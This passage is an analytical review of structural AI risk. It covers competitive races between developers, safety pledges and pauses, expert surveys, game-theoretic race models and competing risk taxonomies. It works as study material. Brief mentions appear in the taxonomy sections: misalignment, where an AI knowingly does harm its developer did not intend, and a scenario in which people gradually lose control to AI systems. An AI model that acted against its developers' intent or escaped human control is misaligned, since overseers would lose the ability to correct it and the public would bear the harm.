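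Another reading of the result is that falling behind may itself impair judgement, since people who are losing often gamble more than they should. The researchers also built the conflict between speed and safety into the game, so the result cannot show whether real developers face the same conflict. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the more general point that competition does not always reduce safety. Legal liability, coordination and customers' preference for reliable products can all push the other way, so the effect of competition has to be shown in each setting.

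Even so, the result fits the essay's account of Uber, because a unit that the chief executive was thinking of closing was in much the same position as a player who had fallen behind.

### Pledges and pauses at AI developers

The companies that build the most capable AI systems have written down some of what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated such a safety framework in 2025. Most of these frameworks are voluntary. They are a useful test of the structural argument because a company usually makes a promise before it knows what it will have to give up to keep it.

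The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out its safeguards for dangerous capabilities, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company that had only misjudged the danger would have no reason to write such a clause. The clause need not reflect a fear of losing customers, because competitors' behaviour also changes how much harm restraint prevents. Holding back a dangerous model prevents less harm when a similar one is already available elsewhere, or when open-weight models are close behind.

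Anthropic's policy of February 2026, which dropped the company's earlier pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, is harder to interpret. A developer could have good reason to drop such a pledge either because it expects its rivals to carry on without it or because it has decided the pledge was badly designed. If competition was the reason, Anthropic should be willing to pause if all its rivals had to stop as well, whereas it should still object if it had come to think pauses were a poor way to make AI safe.

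Competition does not decide every case, even among companies trying hard to overtake one another. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training, and OpenAI shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns.

How much these decisions count against the structural argument depends on what the companies gave up. A company with a three-month lead gives up little by stopping for two weeks, but one that is level with its rivals may permanently lose customers if it cancels a product. A pause can also be in a company's own interest, since a dangerous model may bring lawsuits, new regulation or an embarrassing failure. If the structural argument is right, developers will pause more readily when the harm would fall on them than when it would fall on strangers, and they will find it harder to stay paused while others continue.

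Someone who uses incentives to explain both haste and caution needs to say beforehand which incentives should be stronger, or the explanation will fit whatever the company does. For a pause, that means estimating the sales and the lead the company would lose by pausing, and the damage the company itself would suffer if the model failed. If a developer paused even though it clearly had more to lose from pausing than from a failure, that would be good evidence against the argument.

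Many decisions fall between racing ahead and stopping. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Developers might do this if they were willing to take precautions as long as these caused little delay, but they might also do it if they sincerely believed that the safeguards were sufficient.

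### How experts rate competitive pressure

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They devote separate sections to eight risks, including cyberattacks, loss of control and effects on the labour market, but not to competition between developers. This fits the essay's original idea that competition is a cause that can contribute to many different harms.

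In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) treated competition as a risk of its own. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had 272 participants from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

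The study defined "competitive dynamics" as a race between AI developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. Experts rated its severity at 3.49 out of 5 on average, which put it at the top of the list, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe if current practices continue | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
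|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

The 95% confidence interval for the 16.6% figure runs from 12.0% to 21.6%. It reflects variation among the experts who answered and does not measure their likely accuracy as a group.

As the last column shows, the experts thought that practical measures would cut the chance of a catastrophe from competition by more than half, and the other two risks by a little over 40%. This is surprising if competition is a collective-action problem, which ought to be hard to solve. One possible reason is that the second scenario was described as one in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. A race persists largely because nobody wants to make such efforts alone, so the experts were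 assuming that the hardest part of the problem was already solved.

Saeri and colleagues caution that their participants were specialists in AI risk with no proven record as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Most participants (79%) came from Europe or North America. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of ratings per risk ranged from 34 to 163. When all the experts could choose their three greatest concerns from the whole list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common answers. The study's $100 billion threshold also means that a catastrophe could be purely financial.

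The risks also overlap. If a company rushes out a model and criminals use it for a devastating cyberattack, the same event could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks. Adding up the percentages would therefore count some disasters several times, a problem with any list that includes both a cause and the harms it produces.

Saeri and colleagues' interpretation is close to the essay's argument. They reason that a developer that slows down to invest in safety bears the cost, while most of the benefit goes to society at large. The experts mentioned race pressures and the advantage of being first when they explained the most severe risks. Their answers show that many specialists believe in this mechanism, but they are not observations of companies cutting corners. Some of the experts may also have formed their views from the same few cases, including Uber's.

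In *Unmitigated?*, a companion study, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and found that almost none acknowledged competitive dynamics as a risk. Among the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

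A company gains little by announcing that competition may lead it to release unsafe products, so we would expect this silence if incentives explain it. But most of the 200 companies do not build advanced AI and may have had no reason to think about a race between those that do. The sample also leaves out some of the companies under the most pressure, because several leading developers are not publicly traded.

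## Models of when rivalry reduces safety

A company that neglects safety may gain time on its rivals but lose customers to them. A reader raised this objection after Dafoe wrote in 2020 that intense competition leads decision-makers to cut corners. The reader pointed out that people pay extra for safe cars and baby products, and that companies advertise the safety of their products. When competition does reduce safety, it is often because customers think a precaution is not worth its price. According to a source the reader quoted, only 2% of Ford's buyers chose seat belts when they were a $27 option.

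The reader still expected competition to make AI less safe, but blamed externalities, since an unsafe system can hurt people who neither built nor bought it. The reader thought safety would not be a big problem if AI endangered only developers and their customers.

Dafoe replied that he had meant the safety of the developer, and perhaps of the world, rather than of a customer choosing between products. He agreed that competition encourages safety where safety helps a company win. His argument is about the precautions that do nothing for performance. A company that sells a chatbot has a commercial reason to stop it from insulting people, but much less reason to spend three months looking for a rare failure that would mostly hurt strangers.

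This reply makes the argument harder to refute, because Dafoe defines the safety at stake as the part that does not help a competitor win. Whether the argument matters for AI then depends on how large that part is, which may differ between a chatbot and a weapon.

### Safety that customers pay for

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training and then bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency can pay for further training before they all compete for customers.

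A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take business from its rivals. Each firm therefore spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. For example, suppose five firms sell products that are halfway between unrelated and identical, and doubling the training data halves the cost of accidents. Tsoy's formulas then imply that, as long as the firms do some training themselves, they do about 53% more safety training than they would if they maximised their joint profits.

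Even here, more competition does not always increase safety, because each additional firm reduces the others' earnings and therefore their return on investing. The provider may also invest too little, because its training makes the model safer for every agency but it recovers only part of that benefit through fees. The agencies together would be willing to pay for more training, but each bargains separately.

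Tsoy's results support the reader's objection for everyday errors that embarrass the firms using AI. The results have little bearing on a race between AI developers, because the model has only one developer and leaves out catastrophic risks.

### Competitive pressure as a slope

Dafoe defined competitive pressure as how much an extra unit of effort raises the chance of winning while rivals' effort stays fixed. The pressure is zero in a lottery, where effort makes no difference, and for a company so far ahead or behind that trying harder cannot change the result. It can be high when two companies are nearly level in the race.

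A standard formula for contests shows how the slope affects safety. Two firms compete for a prize worth 100. If one spends *x* on winning and the other spends *y*, the first wins with probability

*x*ʳ/(*x*ʳ + *y*ʳ).

The exponent *r* measures how strongly effort affects the chance of winning. When both firms spend *x*, one more unit of effort raises a firm's chance of winning by about *r*/(4*x*). With a prize of 100, that is an average gain of 25*r*/*x*. The unit costs 1, so each firm spends until *x* reaches 25*r*. The table assumes that each firm has a budget of 60 and spends the rest on safety.

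| Decisiveness *r* | Each firm spends on winning | Left for safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 47.5 |
| 1 | 25 | 35 |
| 2 | 50 | 10 |

Each firm wins half the time in every row, so neither gains anything from the additional effort. Dafoe described this as an externality within the race, since whatever raises one competitor's chance lowers the other's. This externality can exist without harm to outsiders. Even if the money left over protected only the firm itself, a more decisive contest would lead it to accept more danger. A larger prize also increases spending. With *r* still at 1, doubling the prize to 200 makes each firm spend 50 instead of 25.

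The formula also shows why a close race can be intense. When *r* is 2 and both firms have spent 25, one more unit raises a firm's chance of winning by about two percentage points. If the firm has spent 25 but its rival has spent 100, the same unit adds about 0.4 points. Dafoe expected rising pressure to drive some competitors out and to make those who stayed put more into winning and less into everything else.

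*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a formal model of races for dangerous military technology, and also finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. But nobody appears to have measured *r* for AI developers, which would require data on how much an extra month of work or an extra billion dollars improves a company's position. The table also assumes that each dollar goes either to safety or to winning. If some research makes a model both safer and more useful, the firms would give up less safety than the table shows.

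### Bidding with the risk of war

In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays but only the highest bidder gets the prize. In *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of an Oxford handbook, Dafoe used this model to estimate how much danger two great powers might accept in a race for AI. The powers bid with risk instead of money. Both keep racing until one gives up, and by then both have been exposed to the danger.

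Dafoe took from auction theory the result that each of two players will typically pay a third of the prize's expected value. He noted that it assumes rational players who fully understand the game and know this about each other. The fraction also depends on what each player knows about the prize's value to the other. It is one third if each knows its own valuation but knows only that the other's is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum. If both knew that the prize was worth the same to each of them, each would pay half its value on average.

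To turn this into a risk of nuclear war, Dafoe supposed that a leader thinks winning would be as much better than the present as nuclear war would be worse. One could score nuclear war as 0, the present as 100 and victory as 200. The prize is then worth 100 points, and a leader who gives up the equivalent of a third of it accepts a 33% chance of nuclear war.

The 33% is an average over leaders who value the prize differently. If their valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 200, a leader who values the prize at 100 runs an average risk of 25%, and those who value it more run higher risks. The calculation leaves out that a nuclear war would destroy the winner's prize, which should make a rational leader more cautious.

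The estimated risk depends most on how much leaders value victory, which no one has measured. If they thought victory would improve their situation by only a tenth as much as nuclear war would worsen it, the same reasoning would give an average risk of 3.3%.

Dafoe found the result somewhat reassuring, because rational players stop well short of certain disaster. But he also gave several reasons why a real race could be worse. Leaders may be playing the game for the first time, like inexperienced bidders in an all-pay auction, who can end up bidding far more than the prize is worth to avoid losing what they have already committed. Leaders may also be overconfident, or may care more about honour or the survival of their regime than about the material stakes. The dangers of AI are also new, so there is little experience to base estimates on.

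The auction model also assumes that each side can see how much risk the other is taking. If safety is hard to observe and experts disagree about what is safe, each side may believe that it is being careful and its rival is being reckless. Each would then feel justified in taking more risk, though neither meant to be the more dangerous one.

### The number of racers and what they know

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Each team's score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

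A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team does not mind who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

The mathematics is simplest if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d*/*μ*. Winning, instead of letting a rival win, is worth *se* to it, so the gain is *sed*/*μ*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds *d* to the risk of disaster, which costs *d*/*n* on average. The gain and the cost balance when

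*s* = *μ*/(*en*).

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table gives some worked examples.

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Capability range *μ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
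| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72.2% | 67.2% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8.3% | 22.9% |

Disaster is more likely when there is greater enmity between teams and, in these examples, when there are more teams. It is less likely when capability varies more widely among teams, because a team then gains relatively little by skimping on precautions.

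Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead. With *e* at 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead of the second team chooses a safety level of only 0.2, because at any higher level the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake.

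Adding teams can reduce the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, *e* is 1 and *μ* is 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

Emery-Xu and colleagues viewed public information more favourably, finding it less risky than private information in most cases. States that learn about each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically to win. In Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score always wins, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which a small lead brings only a small advantage. Whether governments or companies should reveal what their systems can do therefore depends partly on how much advantage a small lead brings, which again nobody has measured.

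In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if one of three teams stops building AI, the other two usually take more care. With no information, and with *e* and *μ* both at 1, going from three teams to two lowers the chance of disaster from 66.7% to 50%.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found a similar effect in a model of firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the industry has a fixed amount to spend, dividing it among more firms moves money from safety to speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Mergers can help in some of these settings, but a merger might also change the industry's total budget, which the comparison assumes is fixed.

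### Leaders and laggards

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), examines when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to minimise its risks. In the model, two states gain technical knowledge over time, partly by chance, so the one that is behind may catch up. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the powerful version improves its chances in the race but raises the risk of an accident that would hurt both sides.

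Stafford and colleagues found that a close race can be either safer or more dangerous than an uneven one. If the states are only moderately hostile, or one is far behind, the laggard does not use a risky version of the technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it will use a risky version even while behind, and the danger falls if it catches up. They compare this to a foot race. A runner who is far behind gives up, and one who is level can win without cheating, but a runner who is slightly behind may be able to win only by cutting a corner.

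This complicates Dafoe's remark that pressure can be high when rivals are neck and neck. Extra effort may barely improve a laggard's chances of winning, while a reckless move still gives it some chance. Because the effects of effort and risk-taking can differ, predicting how a company will treat safety requires knowing how much extra risk would improve its chances.

Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can make a disaster more likely, an effect they call risk compensation. For example, a state might use a weak version of a technology with a 5% risk of disaster because the powerful version has a 30% risk. If researchers reduce the powerful version's risk to 15% and the state switches to it as a result, the overall risk rises from 5% to 15%. Further research that reduced the powerful version's risk to 4% would leave everyone safer than at the start. Risk compensation matters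 less between bitter enemies, since they are willing to use the powerful version even when it is fairly dangerous.

Greater enmity never reduced the risk in this model or in Armstrong and colleagues', though the two differ in many other ways. This finding is therefore more dependable than those about the number of competitors, their information or the gap between them, which can reverse when the models' inputs change. But both models assume that being safer means being slower or weaker. If safer systems were also more capable, hostile rivals would have a reason to make them safe.

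### A dilemma or a problem of trust

Two simpler games show why it matters how developers rank the possible outcomes. Each of two developers chooses to be careful or fast.

| Choices | Payoffs in a dilemma | Payoffs in an assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 3 each | 4 each |
| One fast, one careful | 4 for the fast one, 0 for the careful one | 3 for the fast one, 0 for the careful one |
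| Both fast | 1 each | 1 each |

The dilemma has the same structure as the football match, with going fast in place of standing up. Trust does not help, because a developer still does better by going fast even when it is certain its rival will be careful.

In the assurance game, a developer wants to be careful if its rival is. If it thinks its rival will be careful with probability *q*, its expected payoff is 4*q* from being careful and 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 2*q* + 1, from going fast, so being careful is better when *q* is above 50%. Two developers will both be careful if each thinks the other is 60% likely to be, but both will go fast if each puts the chance at 40%. Robert Work's position that the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if an adversary did so first also fits an assurance game.

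Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI development is a dilemma. The paper lists five conditions for a dilemma, including that the harmful choice is better for each actor whatever the others do, and that everyone would be better off if all refrained. The paper is preliminary work by a single author. Its conclusion depends on the first of these two conditions, which people who see the race as an assurance game dispute.

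*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects Dasdan's reading in its title and lets readers enter their own estimates of quantities such as the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. That estimate can change a developer's best choice. Suppose two careful developers get 3.5 each, a developer that races alone gets 6 if all goes well, and everyone gets 0 after a disaster. If racing alone carries a one in three chance of disaster, it yields 4 on average, more than the 3.5 from mutual care. If the chance is one in two, racing alone yields 3 on average, so a developer would prefer to be careful as long as its rival was.

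Two developers with the same goals can therefore disagree about which game they are in if one thinks AI is more dangerous than the other does. Evidence of danger could persuade the more optimistic one to prefer mutual care. In a dilemma with the payoffs in the table, developers would choose care only if the payoffs changed, for example through a penalty for going fast.

Care can also be worthwhile in a dilemma if the game is repeated. Suppose each developer is careful until the other goes fast, and then goes fast in every later round. With the payoffs above, neither gains by going fast first if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. This works only if each developer can see what the other did and a single fast move can't win the whole race. Dasdan doubts that AI development meets the conditions for this kind of cooperation.

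### An experiment with a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in such a race. They analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player who got furthest won 100 units of experimental money, or the two split it if they tied.

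Unsafe development also paid more in each round. An unsafe player earned 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one. A safe player earned 1 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one. But at the end, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

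Before the experiment, Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. They also predicted that people's attitudes to risk, which they measured in a separate task, would help explain unsafe choices, but the attitudes did not predict those choices. The findings about rivals and falling behind come from exploratory analyses they ran after these predictions failed. Such analyses are more likely to find patterns by chance, so the results need a new experiment to confirm them.

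The payoffs may partly explain why the maximum risk made so little difference. In a nine-round race, two players who are always safe get 59 each. If one makes a single unsafe choice and the other does not respond, the unsafe player wins the whole prize. Even in the group with a 90% maximum, that choice adds only a 10% chance of a setback, so the unsafe player can expect about 99. But if both are unsafe throughout, each can expect only about 7. The players in that group therefore faced something close to a dilemma, in which each was tempted to make one unsafe choice but both would do far worse if they raced constantly.

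The strongest exploratory finding is how players responded to a rival. When a player had just been safe and was level in the race, a rival's unsafe choice raised the odds that the player would choose unsafely in the next round by a factor of about 1.8. Players may have wanted to keep up, but they may also have been retaliating or copying.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. When both players had been safe in the previous round, those who were further behind were more likely to be unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). After a player had been unsafe against a safe rival, the estimates pointed slightly the other way, with players who were ahead more likely to keep taking risks.

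The setbacks in the experiment also hurt only the player who took the risk, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe were more concerned with dangers to others. People might race harder if the setbacks hurt strangers instead, or they might hold back out of concern for them.

Domingos and Han suggest policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure. Their experiment cannot show that this would work, because every participant faced one rival under the same rules of competition. A direct test would have some people play without a rival, or vary how much an unsafe step raises the chance of winning.

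## Whether structure is a category of risk or a way of analysing risk

In the models of racing, rivalry is a cause of harm, and the harm could be anything from a careless product to a nuclear war. Since 2019, however, many writers have used "structural risk" to name a kind of harm, alongside misuse and accidents. The difference matters to anyone asking how much of the risk from AI is structural, or how much to spend on reducing it, because those questions make sense only if structural risks form a class that someone can count.

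The original essay leaves some room for both readings. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structure a perspective and say that many risks "have structural causes", but their last paragraph also refers to "structural risks" as if they were a category. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) switches between the two readings within a few lines, first calling a problem with AI and reasoning under uncertainty "a current structural risk" and then speaking of taking a structural risk perspective.

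### The case for a perspective

Whittlestone and Sam Clarke wrote their clarifications in 2022 partly because they had become confused about which risks counted as structural. They concluded that structure is primarily a way of analysing risk. An analyst can look for incentives behind any risk, including one usually classed as misuse or an accident. It therefore makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) is structural. Similarly, a historian can study the economics of any war without classifying wars as economic or non-economic.

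Clarke and Whittlestone suggest asking instead how important structural causes are for a particular risk, or how much a change in incentives would reduce it compared with other measures. These questions work better because a single death can have both structural and accidental causes. Suppose AI products kill 100 people a year. Without competition between developers they would kill 40, and with the same competition but more careful engineers they would kill 30. Removing the competition would prevent 60 deaths, and removing the carelessness would prevent 70. These add up to more than 100 because at least 30 of the deaths required both a hurried company and a careless engineer, so removing either cause would prevent them. Nobody can therefore split the 100 deaths into a structural part and an accidental part, but a government can still use the figure of 60, which is the number of lives it could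 save each year by removing the competition.

Clarke and Whittlestone still found it helpful to separate two groups of risks, which correspond to the essay's two questions. One group, which they call "AI risks with structural causes", includes developers giving up safety to keep pace with rivals. It also includes a slower scenario in which companies and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because those that refuse fall behind. In this scenario, people eventually lose control of the future, although everyone involved was competent and meant well.

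The other group is "'non-AI' risks partly caused by AI", where the immediate cause of harm need not involve AI. It would include a nuclear war that starts because AI made missiles easier to find, and an attack with a dangerous new biotechnology that AI helped scientists develop sooner. The grouping cuts across the older division into misuse and accidents, as Clarke and Whittlestone intended, because the attack involves malice and the war need not.

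### Definitions of a separate class

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) credits Zwetsloot and Dafoe with "the concept of structural risks", which it defines as risks caused by the way a system shapes its broader environment in disruptive or harmful ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay uses this wording to describe one of the things a structural analyst looks for. As a definition, it covers AI's effect on structure but omits the other half of their argument, structure's effect on AI. It would exclude, for example, the risk created when a developer drops a precaution because of a rival.

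Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, defines structural risks more broadly, as the dynamics that arise when people develop and use advanced AI within a wider social and technical system. These include incentives, imbalances of power and chains of events in which each side reacts to the other. He starts from Clarke's split and adds a further class:

- **Antecedent structural causes** come before the AI hazard, as when a race leads a company to release an untested model.
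- **Antecedent AI system causes** start with the technology, as when an AI system makes it easier to design a biological weapon.
- **Deleterious feedback loops** run in both directions. China's policy of removing barriers between civilian research and its army increased American distrust, and the United States restricted chip exports. In Kilian's account, those restrictions created a black market in chips and sped up China's own chip industry.

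The feedback loops fill a gap, since one chain of events can easily pass through both of Clarke and Whittlestone's groups. But Kilian mostly classifies causes, and he admits that deciding which cause came first is something of a chicken-and-egg problem. He introduces structural risk as a distinct category but later says that it can be framed "more clearly as a perspective".

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts risks into four areas. Misuse is when a user tells an AI system to do harm. Misalignment is when the system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend, and a mistake is when it causes harm without knowing it. Structural risks come from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would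 not have prevented them. Dafoe is one of the paper's 30 authors.

Later in the same paper, however, Shah and colleagues describe structural risks as harms that no human or AI intends and whose causes unfold slowly enough that there is, in principle, plenty of time to respond. This slow-harm definition does not always match the one-change test. Suppose several banks' trading programs react to one another and crash a market within minutes. The crash may pass the one-change test, but it happens too fast to meet the slow-harm definition. AI companions that distract people from more genuine pursuits, one of the paper's own examples, cause slow and unintended harm, but this harm can fail the one-change test because a person who is losing friends this way could prevent it by putting the phone down.

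Bengio and colleagues use the term "systemic risks" for risks from the widespread use of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. The two they discuss are disruption of the labour market and threats to human autonomy, such as weaker critical thinking among people who rely on AI. Both result from the scale of use. Incentives may be involved, as when an employer replaces workers to cut costs, but a person's critical thinking could weaken without any change in incentives.

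### Systemic risk in European law

Bengio and colleagues caution in a footnote that the European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently. The Act's definition, as quoted in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), covers risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Such a risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to things such as public health, security or fundamental rights. It must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the models.

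The Act applies the "systemic risk" label to models. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) contrasts it with the Act's "high-risk" label, which depends mainly on how people use a system. Software that evaluates job candidates is high-risk because of its use, while the general-purpose model it runs on may pose a systemic risk because of what it can do.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that the Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The paper argues that such capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, because the model must also pose a systemic risk as the Act defines it. *Catastrophic Liability* reads the relevant article of the Act more simply and treats high-impact capabilities as enough.

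On either reading, lawyers can count the models that carry the label, which nobody can do with structural risks, but they learn nothing about incentives from the count. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which argues that a biological model meets many of the criteria, notes that the Act's examples include chemical, biological and nuclear dangers and the ways AI might make weapons easier to develop. The Act would therefore class a terrorist's use of a chatbot to build a weapon as systemic risk, while Google DeepMind would class it as misuse and the international report would class it as malicious use.

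### One death under eight definitions

Suppose a developer's AI assistant runs a safety check before it answers medical questions. A rival's assistant is faster, so the developer turns the check off. Months later, the assistant mistakenly recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, and a patient dies.

The table also includes a scheme from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which used a language model to sort harms reported in the news. Its "Structure/Power Risks" class covers the concentration of power and AI resources in a few companies or governments.

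| Scheme | What decides the label | Label for the patient's death |
|---|---|---|
| Whittlestone and Clarke | Whether incentives made the harm more likely | AI risk with a structural cause, and partly an accident |
| *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* | Whether AI changed the broader environment | Not structural |
| Kilian | Whether the structure or the AI system came first | Antecedent structural cause |
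| Shah and colleagues, one-change test | Whether one change would have prevented it | Mistake |
| Shah and colleagues, slow-harm definition | Whether it was unintended and slow to develop | Structural if the cause is the rivalry, a mistake if the cause is the answer |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malice, malfunction or widespread use | Malfunction |
| EU AI Act | The model's capabilities and the scale of possible harm | Depends on the model, and the rival makes no difference |
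| *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* | The subject of the news report | Operational misuse, which includes unreliable medical advice |

Much of the disagreement arises because the schemes serve different purposes. Someone trying to stop developers from removing checks needs to know why they remove them, but a regulator deciding which models to supervise doesn't.

The result of the one-change test can depend on how broadly an analyst describes the harm. Turning the check back on at this one company would have saved this patient, so under the test the death is not structural. But suppose ten developers feel the same pressure and have all turned off their checks. If the harm is the total number of deaths across the industry, one developer turning its check back on would make little difference, much as one skier's absence barely reduces the risk of an avalanche, so the test would classify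 that harm as structural.

### A residue with vague edges

The slow-harm definition describes structural risks mostly by what they are not. Nobody intends them, which separates them from misuse and misalignment, and they are not quick, which separates them from mistakes. The category therefore contains whatever the other areas leave out. Shah and colleagues' examples include a weaker sense of achievement at work, dictatorships that AI makes more stable, attacks that governments can plausibly deny, and the ethical treatment of AI systems if these turn out to be conscious. It is hard to see how expertise on one of these would help with another.

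Shah and colleagues give a partial answer by grouping risks according to the kind of measure that would reduce them. They say their scheme is "not a categorization", because the areas overlap and leave some risks out. Unclear boundaries do little harm here, since a planner can combine measures from several areas to address a mixed case. But grouping by measure works worst for structural risks, which Shah and colleagues say often need a "bespoke approach", one designed for each risk.

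A related objection is that almost any AI risk counts as structural. Kilian writes that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. David Krueger, an AI researcher, wrote in *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change". He also recommended Clarke and Whittlestone's clarifications there as a good primer, although they argue that if structure is a perspective, it makes no sense to say what proportion of risk is structural.

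One could keep structural risk as a category by setting a threshold for how much structural causes must contribute. Clarke and Whittlestone allow that someone might reserve the term "structural risk" for cases in which structural causes are especially important, as long as they say so and accept that the boundary will be vague. In the example with 100 deaths, a threshold of half would make the deaths a structural risk, because competition accounts for 60 of them, and also an accident risk, because carelessness accounts for 70. With slightly different numbers, the deaths would fall into only one of these categories, though the government's best policy might stay the same.

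It is not a flaw in the structural perspective that analysts can apply it to every risk, as long as they sometimes find that structure mattered little. If an engineer with no deadline and no competitor types the wrong unit into a program, an analyst who looks for incentives should find very little. Kilian lists Clarke among the researchers who think most AI risks are inherently structural, but Clarke and Whittlestone claimed only in their post that any risk can be examined for structural causes, which leaves open how strong those causes are.

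### Blame and the legal ladder

Krueger mainly objected that the word "accident" excuses people who should have known better, and that "misuse" suggests a villain who set out to do harm. He expected the danger to come from people in between, who are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to the world for a large personal benefit.

Rohin Shah, who later became the first author of the DeepMind paper, replied that the words have nearly the opposite effect on him. People blamed Boeing for its accidents, he said, whereas "structural" sounds to him as if the structure is at fault and no specific person or organisation is. Krueger called this a good point and could see a rhetorical argument against the term. But he worried that without it people would conclude that developers just need to be more careful and overlook the incentives that push developers to be less careful.

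Other commenters showed that the connotations of "accident" vary. Olivier Coutu wrote that people who work on road safety are giving up the word because it suggests that nobody is at fault. Steven Byrnes replied with the example of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. President Jimmy Carter's commission on it had "accident" in its name, but its report still assigned plenty of blame. Because people hear the word so differently, a writer who wants to assign blame should name the company responsible as well as the pressure it was under. Explaining the company's actions by its incentives does not excuse them, just as a soldier who shoots as part of a firing squad is not excused because the others are there too.

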